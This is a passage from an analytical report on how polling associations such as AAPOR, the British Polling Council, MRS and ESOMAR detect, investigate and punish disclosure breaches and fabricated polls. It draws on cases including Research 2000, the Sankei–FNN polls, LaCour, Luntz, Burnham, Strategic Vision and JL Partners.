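| 5. Sample | That panel members volunteered; any quotas and incentives | How volunteers differ from other people |
| 6. Mode and language | Online, and the languages offered | The views of people who avoid online surveys |
| 7. Dates | When the interviews took place | Changes of mind since then |
| 8. Sample size and precision | Number of respondents; any error figure, with its model explained | A wrong model, properly explained |
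| 9. Weighting | The variables and where the target figures came from | Differences that no variable measures |
| 10. Data quality | Any checks for bots, speeding or repeat entries | Fake respondents who passed the checks |
| 11. Limitations | A general statement that surveys contain error | Almost anything, as one sentence can serve for every poll |

The most serious gap for this kind of poll concerns the model that turns national answers into constituency results. Unless the pollster reports a measure of precision, AAPOR puts the details needed to replicate the model in the second tier, which pollsters must disclose only on request, within 30 days. If the model overstates a party's vote by two points everywhere, it will award that party seats it is narrowly losing, even though the published items could all comply with the rules.

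The list also covers one poll at a time, so it can't reveal selective release. Suppose a client commissions five identical polls of 1,000 randomly chosen people and publishes only the one that suits it best. Chance alone would make the published figure about 1.8 points too favourable on average, and that poll would still meet every requirement on the list. There is no evidence that the Alliance did this, but a complete disclosure statement could not rule it out.

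The list also doesn't cover how a client or newspaper interprets the results. AAPOR's code separately requires pollsters to correct clients who distort the facts, but it leaves differences of interpretation to professional judgement. The BPC refers complaints about newspaper coverage to the press regulators, but only if the paper belongs to one.

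## How breaches come to light

A disclosure list is only useful if the pollster fills it in honestly. A firm that never made a phone call can still report a sample size, interview dates and a weighting scheme, so an invented poll could satisfy all eleven items. To expose the fabrication, someone has to notice that the interviews never happened.

### Complaints and reviews

Professional bodies mostly wait for complaints. AAPOR investigated three or four in a typical year, or roughly 100 between 1990 and early 2020. Two of its three notable censures in that period began with a complaint. In late 1995 an AAPOR member objected that Frank Luntz had publicised a poll on the Republicans' "Contract with America" without disclosing its methods, and in 2008 someone complained anonymously about Gilbert Burnham's Iraq survey. The third censure, of the polling firm Strategic Vision, grew out of AAPOR's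 own review of 21 firms.

Roughly 100 complaints led to two notable censures, and one review of 21 firms led to a third. These numbers are small, but it makes sense that a review would find more per case, because the reviewers asked every firm the same questions. A complaint depends on someone noticing a problem, knowing that AAPOR takes complaints and thinking it worth the trouble to file one.

Missing details are the easiest breach to complain about, because a reader can see that a report omits its response rate but can't tell from it that an interview never took place. The volunteers who audit members of AAPOR's Transparency Initiative check reports against a list, so an invented poll with good documentation would probably pass their audit.

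### Research 2000

Research 2000, an American polling firm, produced a weekly national poll for the liberal political blog Daily Kos from January 2009. People often praised the polls' transparency because the firm published detailed breakdowns by group and clearly described its random dialling. On 6 June 2010 the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight rated the firm among the least accurate pollsters, and Daily Kos dropped it.

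Mark Grebner, a political consultant, had already noticed odd patterns in the weekly reports and wondered whether they explained the poor record. He examined them with Michael Weissman, a retired physicist, and Jonathan Weissman, a wildlife research technician. None of the three was acting for a professional body. *R2K polls* (Grebner, Weissman and Weissman, 2010) reported three anomalies.

The simplest anomaly involved odd and even numbers. In the poll of 3 June 2010, 43% of men and 59% of women had a favourable view of Barack Obama, both odd figures, and 54% and 34% had an unfavourable view, both even. In all 18 pairs of figures for men and women in that week's table, the two numbers were either both odd or both even. In a real poll a pair should match like this about half the time, so the chance of 18 matches is one in 2¹⁸, or about one in 262,000. Over the whole run of polls, the favourable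 figures matched in 776 of 778 pairs.

One guess is that someone took an overall figure, say 51%, and moved it eight points down for men and eight points up for women. This would produce such a pattern because two whole numbers at equal distances from a third are always both odd or both even. Grebner and colleagues concluded that nobody could have got these numbers simply by polling men and women separately, but said they could not tell from the pattern alone whether someone had made a minor adjustment to real data or done something worse.

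Grebner could make this discovery only because Research 2000 published more than national totals. But a single week's table would have been enough to raise suspicion, and the polls ran for about 18 months before anyone outside the firm checked them.

### Testing for too little variation

The second anomaly was that some poll results were too steady. If you toss a fair coin 100 times, you expect about 50 heads, but if you get between 49 and 51 every time you repeat this, something is wrong. Poll results should also vary by chance, and statisticians know by how much.

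Grebner and colleagues examined Obama's ratings among two small groups, independents (about 600 people a week) and people who gave their party as "other" (about 120). They tracked the gap between the two groups' ratings because a real change in his popularity would move both in roughly the same way and so mostly cancel out.

1. Find each group's margin, the percentage favourable minus the percentage unfavourable. In the week ending 8 January 2009 this was 68 − 25 = 43 for independents and 69 − 23 = 46 for the others. The gap was therefore −3.

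2. Work out how much each margin should vary by luck. Variance is the average squared distance from the average, and for a margin it is

   (100 × (F + U) − (F − U)²) / N,

   where F and U are the favourable and unfavourable percentages and N is the number of people. For independents that gives (9,300 − 1,849) / 600, or about 12. For the others it gives (9,200 − 2,116) / 120, or about 59.

3. Add the two, because the groups are separate samples and each contributes its own luck. The gap should have a variance of about 71, and the square root of that, about 8.5 points, is the typical distance by which it should stray from its average. Over the first 60 weeks the expected variance averaged 80.5, or about 9 points either way.

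4. Compare this with the published numbers. In the first eight weeks the gap was −3, −3, −4, −2, +3, +3, +3 and +3. A single week has a bit less than a 40% chance of landing that close to the average, so eight in a row would happen less than once in 1,000 tries. Over 60 weeks the variance was 9.9, about an eighth of what it should have been.

The chi-squared distribution gives a probability for the last comparison. Multiplying the ratio of the two variances by 59 (one less than the number of weeks) gives about 7, whereas real polls would give something near 59. The chance that real polls would produce a figure that low is less than one in 10¹⁶.

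The third anomaly was in the national totals, which often moved by one point from week to week but very rarely stayed the same. Even if opinion really moved by exactly one point every week, sampling error would make no change the most common result, by a small margin. Psychologists have long known that people who make up random sequences avoid repeating themselves.

### Why an improbable result is not proof

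If Research 2000 had interviewed fresh random samples and simply counted the answers, the chance of such steady results would have been one in 10¹⁶. This is not the chance that the firm was honest, because a pollster might have a legitimate reason for publishing steadier numbers than the formula predicts.

A statistical model that pulled small groups towards the national figure would better explain both the steadiness of the reported results and the jump in Obama's margin among independents, from 45 to 67 in the week of the inauguration. An undisclosed average of the latest eight weeks would cut the expected variance from 80.5 to about 10, very close to the reported 9.9, but it could hardly move that fast.

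So the variance test alone does not rule out an innocent explanation, although even then the firm would have described its methods misleadingly. The other two anomalies make that explanation hard to believe. Grebner and colleagues knew of no estimation method that avoids giving the same whole number two weeks running, and there is no reason a smoothing model would make men's and women's figures both odd or both even.

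Anyone who searches for strange patterns will find some that arose by chance. An investigator who ran 20 tests on each of 50 honest pollsters, with a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm on each test, should expect one false accusation. This hardly matters when the odds of a pattern arising by chance are one in 10¹⁶, but it matters a great deal for weaker results, such as the analysis of Strategic Vision that FiveThirtyEight published in 2009. AAPOR's history describes that analysis as suggesting the possibility of fraud without proving it.

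Even a perfect test could not show whether the owner, an employee or a call centre the owner trusted had made up the data. Individual records and phone logs could settle that. Markos Moulitsas, the founder of Daily Kos, said that Research 2000 had refused to hand over its raw data, according to Research Live's *Daily Kos threatens legal action over suspect polls*. Grebner and colleagues reported that the firm's head had replied promptly to questions but had given no explanations or data.

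Before publishing the report, Daily Kos had asked for documentation of every claim, a review by disinterested outsiders and a chance for the firm to respond. This process was reasonably close to what a professional body would do, and it took a little over two weeks. CBS News' *Ouch* reported that Moulitsas then accused the firm of fraud and announced a lawsuit.

The profession played a small part. Gallup, the polling company, wrote in a commentary that as more firms enter the field, the chance rises that polling is "done poorly or not done at all". AAPOR's history, which runs to early 2020, does not list Research 2000 among its notable censures. The client had dealt with the matter, and outsiders could test the polls because the client published them every week.

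### Invented interviews in Japan

A fabricator who copies real answers is much harder to catch with statistics. On 19 June 2020 the Japanese newspaper Sankei Shimbun announced that someone had falsified 14 telephone polls it had run with Fuji News Network since May 2019. According to Kim's *Sankei Shimbun Poll Manipulated for Over a Year*, a call-centre employee had entered answers without making the calls, and about 17% of all responses were false. The employee blamed difficulty finding enough staff.

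Sankei and FNN had hired a research firm, Adams Communication, which subcontracted about half of each poll's roughly 1,000 interviews to Nippon Telenet, where the employee worked. The newspaper's readers were therefore relying on someone two contracts away from the organisations named on the poll, and a code that binds the pollster may not cover that person.

Later that year Japanese survey specialists discussed the case on a panel, working from press reports. In the published record, Horie, Suzuki and Matsumoto (2020), *フジ・産経事件の教訓* ("Lessons of the Fuji–Sankei affair"), Suzuki pointed out that the culprit was a supervisor rather than an interviewer. A supervisor can alter data after collection, whether the survey is by phone, post or in person. Suzuki thought the supervisor was trying to meet quotas, the target numbers for each combination of age and sex, and had filled the gaps by copying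 answers from real respondents of the same type.

If the invented respondents were random copies of real ones, the published percentages would barely have changed. Suppose the quota was 50 men in their thirties, only 30 answered, and 18 of them (60%) supported the government. Copying 20 of those men at random would add about 12 supporters, making 30 out of 50, or 60%. Ordinary weighting would give the same result by counting each real man as 1.67 people. The fraud is in the claimed sample size. A poll of 1,000 with 17% invented has only 830 real respondents, so its margin of error is at least 3.4 points instead of 3.1.

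Nobody could have found this by comparing the polls with an election result or with other firms' figures. Someone with the individual records could have looked for identical sets of answers, but the contractors held those records. Horie, of the rival newspaper Asahi Shimbun, warned media organisations that their job was not done once they had outsourced a survey and received the data. If money was short, Horie preferred fewer or smaller polls. Suzuki held that clients should supervise the fieldwork, which Sankei and FNN had admitted they did not do.

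The two organisations exposed the fraud themselves, although neither Kim nor the panel explains what first made anyone suspicious. Sankei withdrew its articles about all 14 polls, and both organisations suspended polling. Suzuki also asked them to republish the results without the false answers. The Bank of Japan had done this after interviewers falsified one of its surveys, and the corrected figures differed little from the originals.

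The formal verdict came from the Japanese broadcasters' own ethics body, BPO, rather than from pollsters. In February 2021, BPO's Committee for the Investigation of Broadcasting Ethics issued an opinion on Fuji TV's reports of the polls. BPO's decisions carry no penalty. The broadcaster chooses its own corrective measures and reports on them, and BPO publishes the report.

### What journalists and insiders can find

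Published polls give outsiders some numbers to examine, but most market research stays with the client who paid for it. In February 2018 the German news site Spiegel Online reported on invented interviews in this part of the industry, in a series called "Akte Marktforschung" ("The market research file"). *Der Faktor Mensch* ("The human factor"), a 2018 article in Markenartikel written from inside the industry, said that some clients no longer knew afterwards whether they could trust anyone in the business. It argued that safeguarding quality requires understanding the people who do the work. That may well be true, but such understanding would not help a client find out which interviews were real.

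Staff are best placed to know about a breach because they can see whether anyone is making the survey calls, but they also have the most to lose by speaking up. Journalists can protect them by leaving their names out of a story, or can go undercover, as in the 2026 report on UK polls. Journalists can therefore find breaches that complaints and statistical tests miss, but only where an editor expects a story, and few readers care about fabricated consumer surveys about products such as shampoo.

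### Repeating a study

Another safeguard in academic work is that other researchers may try to repeat it. In December 2014 the journal *Science* published an experiment by Michael LaCour, a graduate student, and Donald Green, a political scientist at Columbia University. The paper reported that a single doorstep conversation with a gay canvasser produced a lasting rise in support for same-sex marriage.

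David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, then at the University of California, Berkeley, began a similar experiment. In their pilot, far fewer people agreed to take the survey than LaCour had reported. They contacted the survey firm they believed LaCour had used, and its staff did not recognise the project. With Peter Aronow of Yale, they then found that the opinions recorded at the start of LaCour's experiment closely matched those in an existing national survey, and that people's later answers changed too regularly. They published their findings on 19 May 2015.

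Green, who had not collected the data, asked for a retraction, and *Science* retracted the paper nine days later. The penalty came from the journal rather than a professional association. LaCour admitted misdescribing the payments to participants and the study's funding, but stood by the results and did not produce the original data.

Broockman and Kalla never got as far as testing the effect LaCour reported, although people often describe the case as a failed replication. They noticed the problem when they tried to do the same work and found how hard it was. In 2016 they reported, also in *Science*, that a similar conversation did reduce prejudice against transgender people. Even a successful replication would not have cleared LaCour, because an invented result can be roughly right, as the Sankei polls probably were.

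Repeating a study is also expensive, and it is a poor way to detect fabricated polls because public opinion changes. Two genuine polls taken a month apart can differ, and a pollster who invents figures close to the average of other polls will look reliable.

### How long discovery took

| Channel | Case | Time until someone raised the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Luntz, methods withheld | About a year |
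| Complaint | Burnham, methods withheld | Over a year |
| Review of 21 firms | Strategic Vision, methods withheld | Under a year |
| Statistical tests | Research 2000, suspected invention | About 18 months |
| Announcement by the client | Sankei and FNN, invented answers | 13 months |
| Journalists | German market research, invented interviews | Unclear |
| Attempted repetition | LaCour, data never produced | Five months after publication |

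The times look similar, at about a year, but the table includes only breaches that someone found, so it doesn't show how long breaches usually last. Suppose 100 frauds began two years ago, and each year somebody uncovers a tenth of those still running. By now 19 would be public, exposed on average about a year after they began, and the other 81 would still be running.

The table also can't be used to rank the channels, because nobody knows how many frauds each one missed. The undetected frauds probably differ from the known ones. Research 2000's published figures had patterns that a person with a calculator could spot. A fabricator would have passed every statistical test described here by having a computer add the right amount of random variation, staying close to other firms' results and selling only to private clients.

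## How complaints are investigated and punished

AAPOR approved its first formal procedure for investigating and punishing reported breaches in 1975. It tried to speed the process up in 1996, when investigators began to confer by email, and again in 2006, when it introduced a standard complaint form. In a history of AAPOR, Johnson calls the procedure "complex and legalistic" and explains that the complexity protects the accused. AAPOR last revised the procedure in May 2009.

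### From complaint to verdict

Anyone may complain to AAPOR about any person or organisation. The complainant signs a form that names the accused, gives the relevant dates and cites the section of the code allegedly violated, and attaches any available evidence. The form goes to the chair of the Standards Committee, who has 45 days to decide, with the agreement of at least one other committee member, whether AAPOR should act.

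Many disputes about disclosure could end at this point. If the complaint is that a pollster withheld details, the chair can ask for them, pass the answer to the complainant and recommend that AAPOR take no action. In more serious cases the Executive Council votes on whether to open a full investigation, which requires a majority of those voting.

An Evaluation Committee of three to five AAPOR members then takes over. Council members and people with a conflict of interest can't serve on it, and only the Council and the committee itself know who its members are. The committee can ask both sides for documents. If the accused sends nothing within 30 days, the committee proceeds with the evidence it has.

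The committee recommends a verdict and a penalty to the Council, which can accept, reject or change them. If the Council rules against the accused, the accused can ask for a hearing and see the evidence beforehand, except for anything that would reveal who complained. AAPOR's president runs the hearing and does not have to follow legal rules of evidence. The Council then votes again, so the body that ruled against the accused also decides the case after the hearing.

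At least two-thirds of the councillors must take part in these votes, but AAPOR does not require a two-thirds majority for a censure. On a council of 12, at least eight would have to vote, and if a simple majority decides, five of them could censure someone.

AAPOR sets a time limit for most steps:

| Step | Days allowed |
|---|---|
| Standards chair decides whether to act | 45 |
| Chair notifies the accused that the Council has opened an investigation | 14 |
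| Evaluation Committee receives the file | 21 |
| Chair asks the two sides for more material | 14 |
| Accused replies | 30 |
| Committee investigates and reports | 30 |
| Chair notifies the accused of the Council's provisional decision | 14 |
| Accused decides whether to ask for a hearing | 30 |
| President notifies both sides of the outcome | 30 |
| **Total** | **228** |

The total does not include the time it takes to appoint the committee, arrange a hearing or wait for the Council to meet. The Council could add as many as 60 days by asking the chair for more information and sending the committee's report back for changes. The limits are guidelines, and missing one does not end the case. Even if everyone met them, a complaint filed on 1 September about an election poll might not be settled until the middle of the following April, five months after the vote.

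### What AAPOR can do to the guilty

AAPOR's Council can censure, rebuke or admonish the accused, publicly or privately, and can suspend or expel members. Censure is the most severe penalty listed for a non-member, or for a firm with no AAPOR members among its principals. The list is open-ended, but it does not include a fine.

Before recommending a censure, the committee has to consider the seriousness of the breach, the accused's record, the harm to the profession and the penalty's effect on the accused's ability to work in survey research. AAPOR does not explain whether a likely loss of work counts for or against a penalty, though a censure is unlikely to deter anyone if the accused loses no work.

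When the Council censures someone privately, it tells the complainant only that it has decided not to take public action. Complainants get the same message when the Council drops a case, so they cannot tell whether it upheld their complaint. The number of public censures is therefore the minimum number of times AAPOR has found against someone.

### Frank Luntz

Before the November 1994 congressional elections, the pollster Frank Luntz reported that at least 60% of the public supported each element of the "Contract with America", the Republicans' list of campaign promises. After a member complained, AAPOR began an inquiry in January 1996 and asked Luntz for basic facts about the research, such as the wording of the questions.

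More people will probably support "stopping frivolous lawsuits" than "limiting the right to sue", although a politician could use either phrase for the same bill. Without the exact wording of the questions, nobody could tell what the 60% had agreed to.

According to AAPOR (1997), Luntz ignored its requests for information for about a year. He then supplied some but refused to let AAPOR publish any of it, arguing that the results belonged to a private client. AAPOR replied that he had been discussing the conclusions in public for nearly two years. A client may keep a poll private, but other people need to be able to check its results once someone uses them in a public argument.

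AAPOR announced the violation on 23 April 1997, after a 14-month investigation. Its president at the time, Diane Colasanto, called the censure unprecedented in the association's history. Luntz later claimed to have "made money off that incident" because his refusal to share information impressed some business clients.

That is only Luntz's account, and he had good reason to play down the censure. But it is plausible, since companies often pay pollsters for research they want to keep from competitors, and AAPOR had just publicized that Luntz would protect a client's results under pressure. If he was right, the penalty in the calculation at the start of this report was negative, and better detection would have made the breach more attractive.

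### Gilbert Burnham

In October 2006 *The Lancet* published a survey by Gilbert Burnham of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues, which estimated that about 654,000 Iraqis had died as a result of the 2003 invasion. The interviewers spoke to more than 1,800 families with about 12,800 members, in a country of roughly 26 million. Each person in the survey represented about 2,000 others, so ten extra deaths in the sample would have added about 20,000 to the estimate. The result depended heavily on which houses the interviewers visited.

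AAPOR began its inquiry in March 2008. In February 2009, after several people asked what it had wanted to know, AAPOR (2009) published the eight requests it had made:

1. the survey's sponsors and sources of funding
2. the original questionnaire, in every language the team used
3. the consent statement, or whatever explanation participants received
4. a full description of how the team selected the sample, including interviewers' written instructions
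5. a summary of what happened at every household in the sample
6. how the team chose the streets, the first house, the route from there and the person to interview
7. how many times the team moved to a different location because of danger, and why
8. whether the totals for refusals and empty houses included those that interviewers passed over on the way to their target of 40 households

The last two groups of details could change how a reader judges the survey. If the interviewers approached 60 houses to get 40 interviews, their success rate was 67%, but leaving out the 20 houses where they got no interview would make it look like 100%. A route that favoured busy streets, where bombs were more likely, would make the estimate too high.

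Burnham replied that the study had used "standard demographic and household survey methods", that the *Lancet* paper described them and that the dataset had been public for some time. The dataset was useful for checking the arithmetic, but it did not show how an interviewer had picked a street. AAPOR asked again several times, and Burnham refused to add anything. According to AAPOR, he did not argue that the information was unavailable or that releasing it could identify participants, a serious concern in wartime Iraq.

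AAPOR announced its finding on 4 February 2009. A spokesman for Burnham's school said the school was disappointed and pointed out that neither it nor Burnham belonged to AAPOR, according to a report preserved by News Sniffer, a site that tracks changes to news articles.

About three weeks later, Johns Hopkins imposed its own penalty on Burnham because the questionnaires had space for names. *Iraqi Death Toll Researcher Barred* (Daily Research News, 2009) reports that the school suspended him for five years for putting participants at risk, but stood by the study's results. *The Lancet* paper had also wrongly reported that the team collected no identifying information.

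The university investigated at the same time as AAPOR, so the censure can't be credited with the suspension. But the questionnaire was the second item on AAPOR's list, and if Burnham had handed it over, anyone who compared it with the published paper could have spotted the discrepancy. A disclosure rule can expose other misconduct in this way, and a refusal to disclose may give an employer reason to look further.

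### Strategic Vision

Strategic Vision, an Atlanta firm that had published polls in New Hampshire and Wisconsin, was the only firm that refused to cooperate with AAPOR's review of the 2008 primary polls. AAPOR (2009) tried for more than a year to find out who had sponsored and conducted the polls, what list or population the firm had sampled from, how it had identified likely voters, what its response rates were and how it had weighted the results.

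The firm's answers to the last three questions could have changed the result substantially. Suppose 1,000 people answer a poll, and a candidate has 60% support among the 500 most likely to vote and 40% among the rest. The candidate is tied at 50% among everyone but leads by 20 points if the pollster counts only the likely voters.

According to Research Live's *AAPOR calls out Strategic Vision over poll disclosure*, AAPOR filed the formal complaint itself. It sent two notices of non-compliance to Strategic Vision's chief executive, David Johnson, who explicitly refused to provide the requested details. After AAPOR told him it had provisionally found a violation, he supplied some of them, but nothing on response rates, weighting or estimation. Johnson asked for a hearing, but none took place, and AAPOR announced the censure on 23 September 2009.

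AAPOR stressed that it had not examined the firm's integrity, the quality of its work or the accuracy of its polls. Days later, FiveThirtyEight published its statistical doubts about the firm's data. AAPOR's investigation could not have settled those doubts, because it covered only whether the firm had disclosed its methods.

Johnson threatened to sue AAPOR but had dropped the idea by the following March. That month Strategic Vision released its first statewide poll in six months, on the race for governor of Georgia. Research Live (2010) reported that the firm had been polling for private companies in the meantime without publicising the results. The new poll included crosstabs, tables that break the answers down by group, which the firm had never published before.

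This is the best evidence that an AAPOR censure changed anyone's behaviour, but it isn't strong. The accusations of possible fraud arrived in the same week and would have worried clients more than a missing response rate. Publishing crosstabs for a new poll also didn't supply the missing facts about the old ones. Still, Johnson had refused to answer AAPOR's requests until a finding was imminent, and Luntz gave partial answers only after a long investigation, so the threat of a verdict did get AAPOR more cooperation than polite letters had.

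### Objections to the procedure

The Burnham case started an argument among AAPOR's members, much of it about whether the association should censure nonmembers. Stephen Soldz, writing on ZNetwork (2009), called censuring a nonmember "highly unusual at best", although he had stopped trusting the survey's estimate after the university's findings.

AAPOR kept to its position in the Luntz case that its code also covers nonmembers, with good reason. Secret methods harm the people who rely on a poll, and those people don't know whether the pollster belongs to AAPOR. If the code covered only members, a pollster who wanted to hide something could avoid it by not joining.

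Non-members have not agreed to AAPOR's code or procedure, and they can't vote for the councillors who judge them. This would be a serious objection if AAPOR could fine them or stop them working, but censuring an outsider amounts to publishing a criticism, which any group may do. AAPOR's wording is more open to question. When it announced that Luntz had "violated the Association's Code of Professional Ethics and Practices", many readers must have assumed that he had once promised to follow it.

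Critics also asked why a committee had to investigate Burnham's methods based on an anonymous complaint, when scientists normally settle such questions through peer review. Johnson answers that peer review at *The Lancet* had already failed to get the details. That explains why someone had to ask for them, but not why the complainant should remain anonymous.

AAPOR knew who had complained about Burnham but did not tell him or the public. History News Network's *Public-Opinion Researchers Censure Hopkins Scholar Over Findings on Iraqi Deaths* reported that the complainant was a member of the association. The complainant's identity hardly matters in a disclosure case, because whether the pollster has released the questionnaire can be checked without trusting the complainant. It would matter much more if a former employee accused a pollster of inventing interviews, since the accused might want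 to show that the witness held a grudge. AAPOR keeps the source confidential in both kinds of case.

Secrecy is awkward for an association that censures people for withholding information. Confidentiality during an investigation is easy to justify, because many complaints turn out to be unfounded and an innocent pollster could lose work over a rumour. An anonymous committee may also find it easier to judge a well-known colleague. These reasons are weaker once AAPOR has publicly found someone in violation. Nine days after censuring Burnham, it published the questions it had asked him, so readers could judge whether they were reasonable, but it did not name the people who had evaluated his answers.

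AAPOR also forbids anyone to keep informal notes of discussions about a complaint. It gives later Councils the retained documents only when they need them, for instance to check whether the accused has a record. These rules limit leaks but make it harder to check whether AAPOR treats similar cases alike.

### Britain's Market Research Society

The Market Research Society (MRS) handles many more complaints than AAPOR. It accredits firms (Company Partners) as well as individual members. In the year to March 2024, it resolved 54 complaints, 48 of them about firms, and had five disciplinary cases (MRS, *Standards and Policy*, 2024). The following year, it resolved 46 complaints, 42 about firms, and had four disciplinary cases (MRS, 2025).

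The two years total 100 complaints and nine disciplinary cases. If all nine cases began as complaints in the same period, about one complaint in eleven led to a disciplinary case. The annual figures don't include outcomes, so they don't show how many breaches MRS upheld.

Of the 100 complaints, 53 were about incentives, the payments and vouchers that firms offer participants. Some probably came from participants still waiting for money they had been promised. Participants know when a voucher hasn't arrived but rarely learn whether the firm weighted the results properly, so the complaints reflect what participants can see more than which breaches are most common.

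The MRS also answers emailed questions about its code through a service called Codeline, which received 599 queries in the year to March 2025, or 13 for every complaint resolved. About half concerned data protection, which is a matter of law as well as ethics. Researchers who ask before starting a project may avoid breaches, and disciplinary figures do not count prevented breaches.

The Market Research Standards Board, which is part of MRS, makes the first finding. Members who contest it can take the case to a tribunal that, according to MRS's *Disciplinary Authority*, includes people from outside both the society and the profession. AAPOR has no such tribunal; its members investigate each case and its Council decides. Under an MRS complaints procedure for firms, the board can recommend giving a firm formal notice to remedy the breach or ending its accreditation.

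In two published findings, MRS ruled against polling firms. It found that Savanta had not taken reasonable care to avoid leading participants to a particular point of view or to make sure that their answers had a clear meaning. Here MRS judged the quality of the questions, which AAPOR did not do in any of its three best-known cases. After a complaint that Omnisis had asked an ambiguous and leading question, MRS found that the firm had not taken reasonable action to stop others from breaking the code.

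Both firms cooperated fully, and as a penalty MRS "formally advised" each of them of the breach. It published the firms' names, which may embarrass them, but the statements don't identify the surveys or quote the questions. Anyone who had read a newspaper story based on one of those surveys would not know from the finding that they should doubt the story.

### ESOMAR's private warnings

ESOMAR, the international association, has the longest list of penalties of the three bodies. Its *Disciplinary Procedures* (2026) allow it to reprimand a member, suspend them for one to two years or expel them for at least three. It can also report them to the authorities. If a member resigns during a case, ESOMAR will still finish it. It pursues non-members only if it thinks this is necessary to protect the code's standards or the reputation of research.

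A subcommittee reviews each complaint, and the Professional Standards Committee then decides whether there was a breach. Each stage has a target of 90 days. For anything more serious than a private warning, the case goes to a Disciplinary Committee, which appoints three members to decide it. The committee's chair, preferably an independent lawyer, has no vote.

ESOMAR may withhold a complainant's name during early enquiries if there is a good reason, but normally reveals it at the formal hearing. If there is credible evidence of a serious risk of retaliation, it can hide some personal details, as long as the accused can still understand the case and respond. These rules balance the interests of the complainant and the accused better than AAPOR's blanket confidentiality.

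ESOMAR's private warnings are more secret than AAPOR's private censures in one respect. The complainant learns the result, but ESOMAR asks both sides to keep it confidential, and anyone who reveals it breaks the code. If a client wins a complaint that a research firm misled it, and the penalty is a private warning, the client can't tell the firm's next customer about the ruling without breaking the code itself.

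ESOMAR publishes the Disciplinary Committee's sanctions by default and reports the names of suspended and expelled members to its annual general meeting. Its procedures don't require it to publish a count of complaints or private warnings, which makes its recent record hard to judge. ESOMAR's *Complaints Report 2015* (2015) lists four complaints that year about a company that had gone bankrupt and eight about another close to bankruptcy. ESOMAR decided that bankruptcy would not normally violate the code unless it was fraudulent. These twelve complaints mostly concerned whether two companies could pay their debts, so their number shows little about the quality of anyone's research.

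### AAPOR since 2009

AAPOR's history lists no notable public censure between Strategic Vision's and early 2020. The later complaints it mentions are minor, such as one in 2017 about a political party that had disguised fundraising as a survey. Perhaps pollsters became more open, or AAPOR settled more cases privately. The Council may also have become less willing to go through a long procedure that ends in a press release.

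Investigations take time and money, and Johnson reports that Council members have occasionally asked whether AAPOR should concentrate on education instead. The three censures give their doubts some support, since none of the three pollsters had fully answered AAPOR's questions by the time it censured them, and one claimed to have profited from the censure. But if the chair asks for a missing response rate and the pollster sends it, the case ends without a censure and the public never hears about it. The known cases are therefore mostly those in which the procedure had already failed to get an answer.

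AAPOR's president proposed the Transparency Initiative the year after the Strategic Vision censure, and it has since reviewed many more polls than AAPOR's investigators ever did. But it has no way to deal with a firm that refuses to answer questions, as Strategic Vision did.

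## Why associations hesitate to punish

In September 2026 the British Polling Council (BPC) faced a case that needed almost no investigation. Undercover journalists had filmed a pollster from JL Partners saying that his firm should have named a client when it published a poll. The day after the broadcast, the council announced that its disclosure rule had clearly been broken. Seven weeks later it still listed the firm as a member.

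### Three polls and an invented donor

The film came from Verbatim, an investigative group founded by journalists from the Center for Climate Reporting. Verbatim's *Dirty Money* describes how the group invented a rich American called Ian Lockwood, played by a Broadway actor, and his son William, played by a journalist. In September 2025 "William" met James Orr, a Cambridge academic, who agreed to help direct the family's money. By the time of the broadcast, Orr was head of policy at the political party Reform UK.

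Between January and July 2026, IL Office LLC, an American company that Verbatim secretly controlled, paid JL Partners £32,500 for three polls. Sugg's *Reform UK under fire over secret foreign donations uncovered in investigation* lists their topics as Labour's planned cancellation of local elections, voters' support for Keir Starmer, then prime minister, and Reform's support among trade union members. The Times and The Daily Telegraph reported the results. Readers did not learn that Reform had commissioned the polls or that a hidden backer was paying, according to Politis' *Undercover Footage Links Reform UK to Hidden Donor Scheme*.

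The BPC's Rule 2.1 covers naming the client. In *British journalism and polling are both utterly implicated*, Dunt (2026) quotes James Johnson, a co-founder of JL Partners, speaking on hidden camera about one of the polls: "we should have disclosed who the client was." Johnson said that Dan Jukes, an aide to Reform's leader, Nigel Farage, had phoned to ask for the poll. The Telegraph put it on its front page and described it as "polling for the Telegraph". Johnson said the paper did not know who was behind it.

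Channel 4 News broadcast the investigation on Thursday 3 September. The next day, Orr and Jukes stepped down pending an internal party inquiry, according to PoliticsHome's *Senior Reform UK Aides Step Down After Undercover Report On Donations* (2026). The BPC announced that there had been "breaches of British Polling Council Rule 2.1" and asked JL Partners for more information. Research Live's *News report on Reform donations prompts polling questions* adds that the MRS, which accredits the firm, referred the matter to its Standards Board. The following week, according to Research Live's *Police to investigate Reform UK donations*, the Metropolitan Police added the polls to an investigation of Reform's donations that it had opened in February 2025. British law bans foreign donations to political parties.

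### What the firm and the party replied

JL Partners said it had believed IL Office was the family office of a UK-based philanthropist. It said it knew the company had some relationship with Reform, but not how close, and had respected the client's privacy. It also defended the accuracy of the polls, which nobody has seriously challenged. In PoliticsHome's *The cost of concealment* (2026), Alastair McCapra, head of the Chartered Institute of Public Relations, accepts that clients may commission polls to get coverage and lead with their best finding, but objects that the client was hidden.

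Reform denied wrongdoing and called the affair a hoax by foreign-funded climate activists. Farage told LBC radio that the party had "broken no laws" and was the victim of entrapment. According to Taha and Maass (2026), in *Two Reform UK officials resign amid donation breach reports*, Orr said the polls were not Reform's because an independent person had paid an independent pollster for them. The party's internal inquiry later argued that the payments were not donations to the party because Jukes had commissioned the polls personally. Reform had promised an independent inquiry, but Ahmed (2026), in *Reform's 'Independent' Donations Inquiry*, reports that a barrister who had previously represented Farage led it.

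These replies matter a great deal under electoral law but hardly affect Rule 2.1, because the client was Reform, Jukes or IL Office, and the newspaper stories named none of them. The BPC could therefore find a breach in a day without deciding who was telling the truth.

Phillips, in *How commissioned polling is laundered into the press*, a guest post for the press-reform campaign Hacked Off, criticises the newspapers for failing to ask basic questions such as who was paying. Dunt reports that both papers deleted their stories and barely mentioned their own part in the affair. The British Polling Council's *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure* describes disclosure as a responsibility that clients and pollsters share, but the council has no authority over clients or newspapers, so it could punish only its own member.

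### An income of £4,000

The BPC's rules allow it to suspend or expel a member. *Farage knows what a poll is worth* (Monaghan, 2026) summarises a POLITICO report on a leaked meeting at which the council's leaders discussed why that was difficult. One officer compared the council to a "bowling club". Its president, Jane Green, called it "essentially a club" whose members had "agreed to play nicely", and warned that if a member sued over a sanction, the officers might be personally liable and could lose their homes. Another person at the meeting put the council's income at £4,000 and the combined turnover of the companies represented there in the hundreds of millions.

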